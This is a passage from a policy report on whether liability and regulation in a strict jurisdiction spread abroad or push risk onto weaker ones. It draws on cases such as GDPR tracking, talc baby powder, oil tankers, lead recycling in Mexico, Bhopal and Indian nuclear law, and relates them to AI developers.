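The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of equal treatment. In 2018 Pinterest's American policy listed the rights to see, correct and delete personal data, but offered them only to users in the European Economic Area. If Europeans saw the same text, Pinterest would count as having one policy for everyone, but Frankenreiter's measure counts it as treating users inside and outside the area differently.

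The studies also measured different protections, some of which are easier than others for a company to limit to customers in one place. A company can check where a customer lives before it agrees to delete their data. But removing an advertising supplier changes how the website works, and keeping the supplier for American visitors alone may take extra engineering. Frankenreiter accepts that his method would miss changes of this kind. The two results are therefore compatible, since some of the GDPR's technical effects could spread, at least briefly, while the legal rights mostly stayed in Europe.

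The two studies also sampled different sites. Most of the fall that Peukert and colleagues found came from less popular sites, while Frankenreiter studied some of the most visited sites in the United States. A small site may have nobody to maintain a second version.

The reasons some companies chose uniform practice are less clear. In the two-market example above, a developer extends a safety measure to the lenient market if doing so costs less than keeping two versions and paying the extra damages. The cost of keeping two versions is partly fixed, so it should weigh most heavily on small companies and make them more likely to choose uniform practice. Frankenreiter tested this on the 70 American sites that had improved their policies for at least some users, and found instead that larger sites were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights. The predicted chance was 23.5%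 for a shopping site with about 22 million visits a month and 40.2% for one with 113 million. The share of visitors from the EU made no clear difference.

The highest predictions were for dating and adult sites, at about 81% for one with 22 million monthly visits. These sites can probably tell Americans from Europeans as easily as other sites can, but their customers have obvious reasons to care about privacy. Frankenreiter therefore thinks customer demand explains much of the uniform practice. He adds that the largest companies may also have hoped to prevent new American laws. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, by contrast, consider their results consistent with firms avoiding the cost of following different standards internally. Seventy sites are too few to rule out that explanation, particularly for technical changes that don't appear in a privacy policy.

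More recent measurements suggest that large websites now routinely vary their tracking by country. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, opened the same 525 globally popular sites from servers in ten countries. The sites connected to 50.5% fewer trackers on average when visited from Germany or Spain than from the eight countries outside the EU. Some European practice had still spread, since 28% of the sites showed a cookie banner in all ten countries. But a banner is easy to add and visible to users, and protects them less than removing trackers would. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" that protects people inside the EU.

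*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) also found little sign of spillovers. Its main estimate was that the GDPR removed about four trackers from an affected site. A stricter comparison, between Europeans on European sites and Americans on non-European ones, showed a smaller effect of about three trackers. The effect should have been larger if the law had also changed many of the sites and visits used as the baseline for the main estimate. However, the stricter comparison can't detect a change that also reached Americans on non-European sites, which is the spillover that Peukert and colleagues measured.

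Comparable laws outside the EU seem to reduce tracking less than the GDPR does. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports that Brazil, India, Singapore, South Korea and South Africa, like the EU, require websites to ask before tracking, but their tracking levels are closer to those in countries that let users opt out afterwards. Yu and colleagues attribute this to enforcement. By March 2026, EU authorities had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, for processing data without a sufficient legal basis. The comparison can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of other differences between the EU and elsewhere, because Germany and Spain were the only countries in the strongly enforced group.

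### Doctors and the national standard of care

American medical negligence law provides a cleaner test of liability's effects, because states changed what courts expected of doctors without a regulator ordering any particular treatment. Many states once had a locality rule, under which courts compared a doctor with others in the same community. Where most obstetricians readily performed caesarean sections, doing one was ordinary care. States replaced this rule with a national standard at different times over several decades.

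Michael Frakes, a legal scholar and economist, studied the effects of this staggered change in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013). He used hospital records to measure how far each state's rates of various treatments and tests were from the national average, before and after the legal change. The gap shrank by 30 to 50% when a state adopted the national standard.

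Suppose obstetricians in one state perform 30 caesareans per 100 births and the national rate is 22. Closing 30 to 50% of that gap would lower the state's rate to between 26 and 27.6. In a state that started at 14, the same change would raise the rate. The national standard therefore moved doctors towards common practice, whether that meant doing more or less, and was not simply stricter than the local one. Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health.

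Frakes and Anupam Jena (2016) later found evidence that the quality of care improved where the new standard required more of doctors than local custom had, and no evidence that it got worse where the new standard required less. Doctors who already did better than the law required seem to have kept doing so.

This is strong evidence that people respond to the content of a negligence standard, and not only to the size of awards. But standards converged because legislators and judges in each state changed the law for their own doctors, so it doesn't show a strict market influencing a lenient one. A doctor in Ohio had no reason to change when a court in another state adopted a new test. For AI developers, the closest equivalent would be courts in several countries comparing them with the best practice of developers worldwide. A developer could then face a similar standard in each country even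 if the awards still differed.

### The end of talc in baby powder

Johnson & Johnson's position with its baby powder was closer to that of an AI developer, since it sold one consumer product in many countries and faced most of the lawsuits in one of them. Plaintiffs alleged that the talc in the powder contained asbestos and had given them cancer. In 2018 a jury in St Louis awarded 22 women $4.69 billion, which an appeal court later cut to about $2.1 billion. The company has always maintained that its talc was safe and free of asbestos.

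In May 2020, when it faced more than 19,000 lawsuits over talc, Johnson & Johnson announced that it would stop selling its talc-based baby powder in the United States and Canada. It kept selling the powder elsewhere for about three years, and announced in August 2022 that it would switch to cornstarch worldwide in 2023. No US regulator had banned the powder, although the Food and Drug Administration had found traces of asbestos in a bottle in 2019, and the company had recalled about 33,000 bottles.

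The company gave a different reason for the North American decision, saying that demand had fallen because habits had changed and because misinformation and lawyers' advertising had put people off. Baby powder made up only about 0.5% of its American consumer health business. The company attributed the worldwide change to differences in demand between countries and a wish to simplify its product range.

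The effects of litigation and falling demand are hard to separate because the lawsuits partly caused the fall in demand. Lawyers advertised for clients, newspapers reported the verdicts, and parents stopped buying the powder. Under either explanation, the product would disappear first in the country with the most lawsuits. Canada might have been a useful comparison, since it had fewer claims, but its health ministry had proposed in 2018 to classify some uses of talc as harmful. Withdrawing the powder from Canada could have been a response to that proposal, or it could just have been convenient to supply North America as one market.

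Damages alone don't seem to explain the withdrawal. Many plaintiffs had used the powder for decades before they became ill, so most of the company's expected liability came from bottles it had already sold. Stopping sales could only prevent claims from new users, though for a small product even a modest number of those could outweigh the profit. The company also had little reason to fear that juries would treat the withdrawal as a confession, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement as proof that the earlier product was defective.

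The worldwide decision is more relevant to liability across borders because it ended talc sales even in places with few lawsuits. The cornstarch version had existed since 1980, and the company had already spent three years selling talc in some countries and not in others, so the decision can't be explained by the need to develop a replacement or by difficulty in managing two ranges. Worldwide publicity could have reduced demand in those places too, and selling abroad what the company no longer sold at home was embarrassing. The company was also preparing to spin off its consumer business, which would be easier to sell to investors without a notorious product. British claimants brought a large group action only in 2025, after the powder had gone from the shops, although the company may have expected such claims.

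American litigation probably contributed to Johnson & Johnson's worldwide withdrawal of talc-based baby powder, mostly by damaging the product's reputation. The best way to check would be to compare sales in each country before and after the largest verdicts. Scientists still dispute whether talc causes cancer, so it is unclear whether the withdrawal made anyone safer, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified talc as probably carcinogenic in 2024.

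### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which contained a liability rule and a design rule. Only the design rule spread to other countries, though people sometimes credit the whole Act with making tankers safer around the world.

The Act made shipowners strictly liable for clean-up costs and damage, up to a limit. It raised the main federal limit for tankers from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's volume. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15 million to $120 million. The limit did not apply if the owner had been grossly negligent or had broken a federal safety regulation, and states could impose unlimited liability of their own. Some oil companies responded by changing who owned the ships.

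The design rule required new tankers trading to the United States to have double hulls, with a space between the outer plating and the oil, and set dates between 1995 and 2015 for retiring older ships. In 1992 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a similar requirement for new tankers but also allowed alternative designs that the United States rejected. The IMO brought forward the retirement of single-hulled ships after the *Erika* spill off France in 1999 and the *Prestige* spill off Spain in 2002.

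This spread fits Bradford's conditions well. The United States was a huge importer of oil, and a double hull is indivisible because an owner can't remove it between voyages. An owner who wanted the option of American cargoes had to build a double-hulled ship and then used it everywhere. Owners could still send older ships to ports with weaker rules, and it took international regulation to end that practice.

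Other countries did not copy the American liability rule. Most stayed in an international compensation system, outside which the United States remained, that set lower limits on shipowners' liability and made those limits harder to break. So if double hulls made a spill off Spain less likely, that was mainly because of design rules, not the damages an American court might award.

The liability rule in the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 may have changed how owners ran their ships. Spills in American waters fell in the early 1990s, when most tankers still had single hulls. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the Act in 1998 attributed the fall partly to owners' awareness of what a spill could cost them. But large tanker spills worldwide had already fallen from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about nine a year in the 1980s, so some of the later fall would probably have happened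 without the Act.

Fear of costs may also have affected tanker design. In April 1990, four months before the US Oil Pollution Act became law, the oil company Conoco announced that it would order only double-hulled tankers. It had watched Exxon spend about $2 billion cleaning up the Exxon Valdez spill, but it could also see that Congress was about to legislate. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) later estimated that double hulls cut the average size of a spill in a tanker accident by 62%. This shows the value of the design, but not whether higher liability alone would have made owners adopt it.

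### Which cases are about liability

The doctors Frakes studied are the only clear example of liability changing behaviour, because the legal standard changed and no regulator prescribed the treatment. But each doctor worked under one state's law, so the example provides little evidence about whether a company that adopts a precaution for a strict market would also apply it in a lenient one. The talc withdrawal did cross borders, and lawsuits probably helped to cause it, but it is a single case in which a close substitute was already on sale and the product earned little. A developer whose main product attracted as many lawsuits would lose far more by withdrawing it.

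The car and double-hull cases show only that regulation can spread. The oil legislation also included a tougher liability rule, which may have made shipowners more careful in American waters, but that rule did not spread beyond the United States. The GDPR is mostly regulation too. Its joint responsibility rule may have led websites within its scope to drop suppliers, but nobody has separated the effect of possible damages from that of possible fines. Studies of these three cases can help predict which safety measures a developer would find hard to vary by country, but they can't show that the prospect of paying damages would make it adopt them in the first place.

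## Past cases in which places with weaker rules bore more risk

Strict rules in one place can leave people elsewhere with more of the risk. A company may move a hazardous activity to a country with weaker rules, exposing people there to a new danger. Or it may make its product safer for the strict market but keep selling a less safe version elsewhere, leaving buyers there about as exposed as before.

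Economists have measured the first route mostly by studying pollution rules. Those rules set limits or prices in advance, so the results show how readily a risky activity moves, but not how a company would respond to the prospect of lawsuits.

### Old car batteries

Recyclers recover lead from old car batteries by melting it, which releases some into the air. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, studied the effects in both countries.

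After the United States set a new limit on lead in the air, monitors within two miles of lead-emitting plants recorded a 44% fall in lead levels in places that had been over the limit, relative to places that already met it. Most of the places over the limit were near battery recyclers. Cleaner production may explain part of the fall, but much of the recycling also moved to Mexico. American exports of used batteries to Mexico had been flat since 2005, but they quadrupled between January 2009 and the end of 2014. By then, five of the 15 American recycling plants that had been running in 2007 were no longer operating.

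Mexican recyclers' value added (output minus the cost of materials and other inputs) grew correspondingly, rising by 243% between 2008 and 2013 after a rise of 62% in the previous five years. Over the same two periods, related metal industries in Mexico went from average growth of 78% to a fall of 2%.

Tanaka and colleagues then compared babies born to mothers living within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies born to mothers two to four miles away. After the American rule changed, the share of babies weighing under 2.5 kilograms rose by two percentage points more in the nearer group, from a starting level of 9.5%. The increase came from hospitals run by the Ministry of Health, which mainly serve poorer families outside the social security system. The rise in those hospitals was 4.8 points, from 12.8%. Tanaka and colleagues found no clear effect in private hospitals or other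 public ones.

The evidence that battery recycling moved to Mexico is strong, because exports, American closures and Mexican output all changed at about the right time. The health evidence is weaker. Nobody systematically measured lead in the air outside Mexico City, so the researchers had to infer that the plants caused the change in birthweight. Their overall estimate is about ten times what an earlier American study found near newly opened industrial plants, although battery recyclers emit unusually large amounts of lead. The effect also appeared as early as 2009 and did not grow as exports kept rising. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that public pressure on the plants may have reduced the harm in later years.

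The study did not measure how much babies near the American plants benefited, so the rule's total effect on health in the two countries is unknown. There is clearer evidence that the rule shifted risk to people in the other country, who had no vote on the American limit.

### Foreign factories

Battery recycling may be an unusual industry. Hanna (2010), in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*, studied American manufacturers more broadly and found a smaller shift. The Clean Air Act Amendments require states to impose tougher rules on factories that emit a pollutant in counties that fail the national air standard for it. Hanna could therefore follow companies from 1966 to 1999 and compare those in the same industry whose factories happened to be in different counties.

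Because of the tougher rules, the affected companies' assets abroad in polluting industries grew by 5.3%, and they produced 9% more there. In a 2006 version of the paper, Hanna calculated that the extra foreign assets equalled only about 0.6% of the companies' domestic assets in the same industries. Large companies accounted for most of the increase. They seem to have expanded factories they already had abroad, since the rules did not lead them to start new foreign investments or enter more countries.

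The companies also did not favour poorer countries, where environmental rules are usually weaker. A factory needs workers, suppliers and reliable courts as well as permission to pollute, and complying with environmental rules made up only about 2% of American manufacturers' production costs.

Hanna's estimate probably understates the effect a uniform national rule would have had, because companies could escape the tougher rules by moving to another American county. But the sample contains only companies that produced abroad at some point, which biases the estimate upwards because those companies can move more easily than most.

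### Carbon emissions

Two studies of carbon dioxide emissions used the same survey of large companies but reached different conclusions. *Exporting Pollution* (Ben-David, Jang and colleagues, 2021) compared the emissions that 1,970 listed companies reported in each country between 2008 and 2015, based on how strict environmental policy was in each company's home country. When home policy was stricter by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much countries vary, companies emitted 29% less at home and up to 43% more abroad.

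Those percentages start from different totals, so they do not mean that the policies backfired. Companies from stricter countries still emitted about 14% less worldwide. That reduction halved when Ben-David and colleagues accounted for outsourced production, though few companies reported it reliably.

In the same study, tighter policy at home was followed by more emissions abroad, but changes in the foreign country's policy made no detectable difference. If AI companies behave similarly, a government that weakens its liability law to attract them may gain little unless other countries are tightening theirs.

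Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, tested whether companies moved emissions out of Europe in response to the EU scheme that makes large emitters hold a tradable permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Of the 1,122 companies they studied, 261 owned a factory or power station in the scheme. Europe's share of those 261 companies' emissions did not fall faster than it did at the others, even in industries that the European Commission considered likely to leave.

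A finding of no effect may only mean that the data were too noisy to reveal one. In the 2021 version of their paper, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues therefore calculated the largest shift their results could have missed. For every 100 tonnes of emissions that the regulated companies cut in Europe between 2008 and 2014, at most about 14 could have moved elsewhere.

The two teams' policies differ more than their data. Ben-David and colleagues measured a home country's environmental policy as a whole, while the other team studied only a permit scheme. That scheme was mild, because the price of a permit fell from €24 a tonne in 2008 to €4 in 2013 and the industries most likely to leave got many of their permits free. The comparison companies in the permit study could also be subject to other European climate policies. If those policies pushed emissions abroad in both groups, the study would not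 have detected it.

Later evidence suggests that European carbon pricing moved some emissions to Africa. Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, mapped almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals and used geographical data to estimate emissions around each site. When a multinational's exposure to European carbon prices rose by one standard deviation, emissions near its African subsidiaries rose by more than 2%. The increase was larger where local environmental rules were weaker. After France introduced a carbon tax in 2014 and Germany did not, emissions near French-owned subsidiaries rose by about 2.4% more than those near German-owned ones.

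The African result doesn't necessarily contradict the permit study. Africa accounts for a small part of most multinationals' emissions, so a 2% rise there could easily fit within the 14 tonnes in every 100 that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could not rule out. The rise would still matter to people living near the African sites if other pollutants increased along with carbon dioxide. However, the African estimates cover whole areas around the subsidiaries, so they may include emissions from neighbouring businesses.

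### Banks that lent more freely abroad

Banks are more like AI developers than battery recyclers are, because a bank can take risks in another country without building anything there. *When the cat's away the mice will play* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 businesses in 16 countries. Banks whose home countries placed tighter restrictions on their activities had lower lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements at home, which make a bank fund more of its lending with its owners' money, were also associated with lower standards abroad, but less strongly.

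Strictness wasn't the only factor, since banks from countries where it was easier to open a new bank also lent less carefully abroad. Easier entry is a looser rule, but it increases competition and lowers profits at home. Lower profits at home, whatever their cause, may lead banks to take more risk abroad.

Ongena and colleagues found stronger effects where the home country supervised its banks less efficiently. A competent home supervisor can examine a bank's loans wherever they are. Liability has no close equivalent, because a court hears about a foreign risk only after it has hurt somebody who sues. Popov (2012) concluded in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?* that reducing risk in one market may push it into another.

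Weaker rules abroad can also increase risk in a bank's home country. *Cross-border banking, intragroup exposures and risk-taking* (Cuijpers and Vlahu, 2026) analyses what happens when regulators relax the limits on financial dealings between companies in the same banking group. The parent bank can then draw on its foreign affiliates' resources and take more risk in its home market, particularly if the affiliates face weaker rules on how much ready cash to hold. This may endanger depositors in the home country.

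### The same car with fewer airbags

Carmakers provide the best-known examples of the second route, in which a company sells a less safe version where rules are weak. In January 2014 Global NCAP, a British charity that promotes crash testing, published test results for the basic versions of five popular small cars in India. Each car hit a barrier with part of its front at 64 kilometres an hour, and all five scored zero stars out of five for protecting adults. India did not yet require cars to pass this kind of test.

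One of the five was the Volkswagen Polo, which had earned five stars in Europe in 2009. The two ratings are only roughly comparable, because the European rating also covered side impacts and pedestrian protection. But the Indian Polo's body kept its shape in the crash, and its main weakness was that the basic version had no airbags. Volkswagen stopped selling that version in India and asked Global NCAP to test one with two airbags, which earned four stars.

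Airbags are a divisible safety measure, since a factory can fit them to cars for one country and leave them out of cars for another. A car's structure is harder to vary, but some manufacturers do so. Several Indian versions of Renault's Kwid scored zero stars in crash tests in 2016. The following year, Global NCAP's Latin American partner gave three stars to the Kwid built in Brazil, which had a stronger body and four airbags as standard. Renault therefore varied the car's safety even between two countries whose rules were both less strict than Europe's.

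Other well-known comparisons involve cars that were less alike. In October 2016 Global NCAP and its partners crashed a Nissan Tsuru, the company's cheapest saloon in Mexico, into a Nissan Versa, its cheapest in the United States. Both were built in Mexico. The dummy in the Tsuru showed injuries that would probably have killed a driver, while the one in the Versa showed far less serious ones. But the Tsuru was an early 1990s design with no airbags, so the crash compared an old design with a modern one.

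A similar test in 2020 used two Nissan pickup trucks, a new one from South Africa and a second-hand one from Europe. The used European truck protected its driver much better. The South African model belonged to an older generation, so this test too was stronger evidence that companies keep selling obsolete designs where the law allows it than that they remove safety features from current ones. The difference hardly matters to the driver, but it matters for predicting what a company will do, because keeping an old product on sale costs much less than designing a worse version of a new one.

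Publicity seems to explain Volkswagen's decision, since Indian law had not changed. Nissan's reason for dropping the Tsuru is less clear. It announced shortly before the crash test that it would stop making the car in 2017, but Mexico was also tightening its safety rules. India began requiring new models to pass crash tests in 2017 and extended the rule to all new cars in 2019. Tata's Nano was one of the five cars that scored zero in 2014. Another Tata model earned five stars in 2018, and the company used the result in its advertising.

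The tests probably worked by giving buyers information they could not otherwise get, as a hygiene rating would for Shavell's diners. A carmaker with a good published rating can charge more for safer cars even in a country where nobody would sue it.

Manufacturers have a serious argument for selling basic cars. In India, a family that can't afford a car with airbags may travel by motorcycle, which is far more dangerous than a small car without airbags. Crash tests don't show whether a stricter rule would save lives overall, because they measure what happens to people in the car, not how many people would ride motorcycles instead.

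The comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of damages. American drivers can sue over a badly designed car much more easily than Indian drivers can, but American cars must also meet federal crash standards, and nobody has worked out how much of the difference in safety comes from the lawsuits.

### Bhopal

The gas leak at Bhopal is mainly a case about liability. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical, at a pesticide factory in central India. The contents overheated, and about 40 tonnes of gas drifted over crowded districts nearby. The Indian government has counted more than 5,000 deaths, and other estimates are several times higher. The American chemical company Union Carbide owned just over half of Union Carbide India, which owned the factory.

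Union Carbide also made methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, and investigators soon compared the two plants. Institute had computerised monitoring, while operators at Bhopal relied on manual instruments. Managers at Bhopal had shut down the refrigeration meant to cool the tank, and a flare tower for burning off escaping gas was out of service for repairs. American inspectors from the parent company had reported serious safety problems at Bhopal in 1982. In March 1985 Union Carbide's chairman said that a plant in that condition should not have been operating.

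In September 1984, a Union Carbide safety team warned that a runaway reaction could occur in a storage tank at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. The company did not pass the warning on to the Bhopal plant, and later explained that the two plants used different cooling systems.

Strict American liability had not made Union Carbide consistently careful at home, however. US regulators counted at least 28 leaks of methyl isocyanate at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, in the five years before the Bhopal disaster. In August 1985, after the company had spent millions of dollars on improvements there, another chemical leaked and more than 130 people needed hospital treatment.

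The cause of the leak is also disputed. Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker deliberately let the water in. Critics blame poor maintenance and cost-cutting at a factory that was losing money. The refrigeration and the flare tower were meant to limit the damage from a reaction, whatever caused it.

Lawyers filed about 145 lawsuits in American courts, and the Indian government, which had passed a law making itself the victims' sole representative, sued in New York. It argued, unusually, that its own courts were too slow and inexperienced for the case. In May 1986 Judge John Keenan sent the claims to India. He found that most of the witnesses and records were there, and that Indians had done much of the plant's detailed design and run it day to day. He also thought India had the greater interest in setting safety standards on its own territory.

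Keenan required Union Carbide, among other conditions, to accept the Indian courts' authority and pay any judgment they reached fairly. An appeal court upheld the dismissal in 1987 but removed the payment condition, reasoning that New York law already allowed Indian judgments to be enforced.

India had asked for about $3 billion. In February 1989 the two sides settled for $470 million, roughly 5% of Union Carbide's sales in the year of the disaster, and the company's share price rose on the news. Indian tribunals eventually awarded compensation to about 570,000 people, so the settlement came to a little over $800 each before interest. Most of the injured received 25,000 rupees, then worth less than $1,000, and a second payment of similar size more than a decade later. In 2023 India's Supreme Court rejected the government's request for more.

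The *Exxon Valdez* spill happened five weeks after the Bhopal settlement. It killed nobody directly, but Exxon spent about four times the settlement amount on the clean-up. Clean-up costs and compensation for injuries are not directly comparable, but the contrast gives some idea of how much less a disaster could cost an American company when it happened in India.

The Indian government wanted foreign companies to manufacture locally instead of importing, and the factory made pesticide for Indian farmers, so Union Carbide did not necessarily go to India to avoid American lawsuits. No one has shown that managers neglected the plant because they expected Indian awards to be low. But Bhopal does show that a company could run the same hazardous process in two countries with different precautions, and pay far less for an accident in the one with the weaker precautions. A manager who had foreseen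 this would have had less financial reason to repair the refrigeration at Bhopal than at Institute.

### Why some risks move more easily than others

Battery recycling moved on a large scale partly because used batteries and the lead recovered from them are both worth transporting. Mexico was next door and was one of only two countries to which American companies could legally send used batteries. Staying was expensive because meeting the new limit would cost 14 American plants $9.6 million a year, or nearly $700,000 each, according to a 2011 estimate.

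Tanaka and colleagues note an argument that such cases are rare because industries with high pollution-control costs tend to be the hardest to move. Cement works and oil refineries, for instance, require huge investments in fixed equipment. Even among battery recyclers, some investment went to the place with stricter rules. The car-parts company Johnson Controls announced a new recycling plant in South Carolina in 2009, a few months after the limit took effect. Building good filters into a new plant costs less than adding them to an old one.

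Software is much easier to transport than batteries, because a developer can copy an AI model to another country in hours without a customs inspection. Data centres are fixed, but developers can rent space in other companies' data centres, and many developers already have staff and computers in several countries. The manufacturers Hanna studied mostly expanded factories they already had abroad, so the AI companies best placed to shift risky work are probably large ones that already have foreign offices.

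When a recycler sends batteries to Mexico, the pollution falls on people in Mexico and the American limit no longer applies. A chatbot developer that moves its engineers abroad but keeps its customers in Spain usually remains liable to them under Spanish law. Cheap transport therefore gives the developer of an ordinary consumer product less reason to move than it first appears.

Moving to a place with weaker liability rules saves a developer more when the people at risk are near the work. When Uber moved its driverless car tests from California to Arizona, the cars endangered people in Arizona instead of people in California. The same would apply to trials of a household robot or of an AI system that adjusts patients' medication. For an AI agent that could escape a test and damage computers anywhere, the saving depends on whether distant victims could realistically sue the developer in the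 place it moved to.

If liability adds little to a developer's costs, like the 2% that environmental rules added for Hanna's manufacturers, good engineers and cheap electricity will usually matter more in choosing a location. A company that fears one ruinous verdict might choose differently, even if the average cost of liability is small. The pollution studies can't show how such a company would behave, because a factory that emits a known amount each year can predict what the rules will cost it.

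AI developers could sell less safe products in countries with weaker rules, as carmakers have done. A developer can include a safety filter in one country's version of a chatbot and leave it out of another's, much as a carmaker can with airbags. Retraining the model is more like strengthening the car's body, because keeping two versions costs more. A developer can also keep selling an old model in lenient markets after a safer one replaces it elsewhere, as Nissan did with the Tsuru in Mexico, although a developer that runs models on its own computers pays to keep each one available. Outsiders could detect these differences more cheaply than they could with cars. Global NCAP had to buy and crash cars, while a researcher can put the same questions to a chatbot from two countries in an afternoon.

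## Past cases in which suppliers left the strict market

High liability sometimes removes a product from a market instead of making it safer. In the two-market example, the supplier left the strict market once the expected payment per accident there passed 6,800. Whether people in that market are safer afterwards depends on what they use instead.

### Nuclear reactors in India

Most countries with nuclear power make a plant's operator liable for an accident and protect the companies that supplied the equipment. India departed from this in 2010, a few months after a court convicted former managers of the company that ran the Bhopal factory. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act capped what the operator owed victims, but let the operator recover that money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident. According to *SHANTI Act*, a guide by the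 law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, this exposed suppliers to open-ended liability and was a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India.

India's nuclear liability Act let an operator recover from its suppliers only the compensation it had paid. The Act capped that amount at 15 billion rupees, or about $170 million at recent exchange rates, while a large reactor costs billions of dollars, so this clause alone did not create open-ended liability. But suppliers also worried about a section that preserved claims under other laws, because victims might have used it to sue them directly with no cap. The Indian government said the section did not apply to suppliers, but its view did not bind the courts.

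American and French companies had planned several reactors in India but did not start building any of them between 2010 and 2025. Russia's state-owned Rosatom kept building at Kudankulam in southern India, including reactors agreed after the Act. A state-owned supplier can probably rely on its government to absorb a large loss.

Liability was one of several obstacles to the American and French nuclear projects in India. World Nuclear News' *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill* notes that Indian law also barred private and foreign companies from investing directly in nuclear plants. The American supplier Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, its French rival Areva needed a state rescue, and people living near the proposed sites protested. In 2015 India set up an insurance pool that covered suppliers as well as operators, but the projects still did not start. Either the insurance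 did not cover the claims that suppliers feared most, or the other obstacles mattered more than liability.

India changed course on 20 December 2025, when the president assented to a new nuclear law, the SHANTI Act (Sharma, 2026, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*). It replaced the 2010 Act and ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract allows it or if someone caused the accident intentionally. According to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), the cap on an operator's liability for the largest plants doubled to 30 billion rupees, and the government covers further losses up to a total of roughly $400 million. The caps are much lower for small reactors, and Mondaq lists one of $11 million. The Fukushima disaster led to tens of billions of dollars in compensation,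 so victims of a severe accident in India could go largely unpaid under either the old law or the new one.

Rathore (2026) objects in *Shared Liability* that the old recourse clause gave suppliers a critical incentive to make their equipment safe. That incentive could not improve reactors that were never built, but it did apply to Rosatom and the Indian companies that supplied existing plants. Operators can still negotiate a similar right of recourse in their contracts. The Wire also criticises the new law for barring civil courts from hearing nuclear claims.

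It is too early to say whether suppliers will come back. Reactor sales take years to negotiate, so expressions of interest in the first year would be weak evidence of a return. *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies openings for American companies but argues that India is unlikely to get the nuclear revival it hopes for, because solar and wind power with storage usually cost less than new reactors.

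If the 2010 Act did keep reactors out of India, it may have led to more deaths. India gets most of its electricity from coal, and air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting major nuclear accidents.

### Materials for medical implants

The evidence is stronger for American medical implants in the 1990s, where the suppliers' withdrawal is well documented. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2022) studied what happened to the companies that depended on those suppliers. The figures below come from the paper's 2019 version.

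Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Surgeons found that its implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990 after many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits, although each implant contained only five cents' worth of its polymer and the sales had earned it a few thousand dollars in total. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or over $61,000 per lawsuit.

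DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many suppliers that stayed required buyers to promise to cover the suppliers' legal costs and to prove they had the insurance or assets to do so.

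American law already gave suppliers of raw materials considerable protection from liability, as DuPont's record in court shows. DuPont's expected liability was therefore small, but the cost of successfully defending lawsuits was enough to make it leave the market.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where most of the failures and lawsuits had occurred. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices after 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. Companies of all sizes filed fewer patents, but the drop was smaller among the six largest, which could more easily offer suppliers insurance or find materials abroad. DuPont's patenting of the affected polymers did not fall, because implants were a small part of its market.

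Foreign implant makers suffered less than American ones. They had better access to polymer suppliers outside the United States, some of which had few American assets or sales and considered foreign customers less risky than American ones. Both groups faced American liability when they sold devices in the United States, so the difference suggests that the loss of suppliers caused much of the decline. Strict liability in the United States had put American manufacturers at a disadvantage.

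In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials and components from liability unless they helped to design, test or make the implant, or the material was defective. Within four or five years, implant patenting returned to its earlier level relative to patenting of other devices. By then implant makers had also found new suppliers and offered existing ones better terms, so the Act may not have caused all of the recovery.

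The withdrawal probably did little to protect patients, because suppliers refused to sell materials for heart valves and pacemakers as well as for the jaw implants that had failed. Galasso and Luo value the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but do not fully account for injuries the devices might have caused. The figure is a rough illustration because it applies estimates from 2009 to 2015 to the 1990s.

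*Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020) examined the opposite change, a reduction in liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court shielded medical device manufacturers from some claims under state law if their devices had passed the regulator's most rigorous review. Approvals then rose in high-risk categories compared with low-risk ones, which suggests that manufacturers had been holding some risky devices back. The study does not show whether patients benefited from those devices.

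### Radiation scanners

Pressure over safety can also lead companies to improve a product. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during CT scans. The hospital had set its scanner wrongly. Newspapers covered this and similar accidents for two years, and regulators eventually counted about 385 affected patients at six hospitals.

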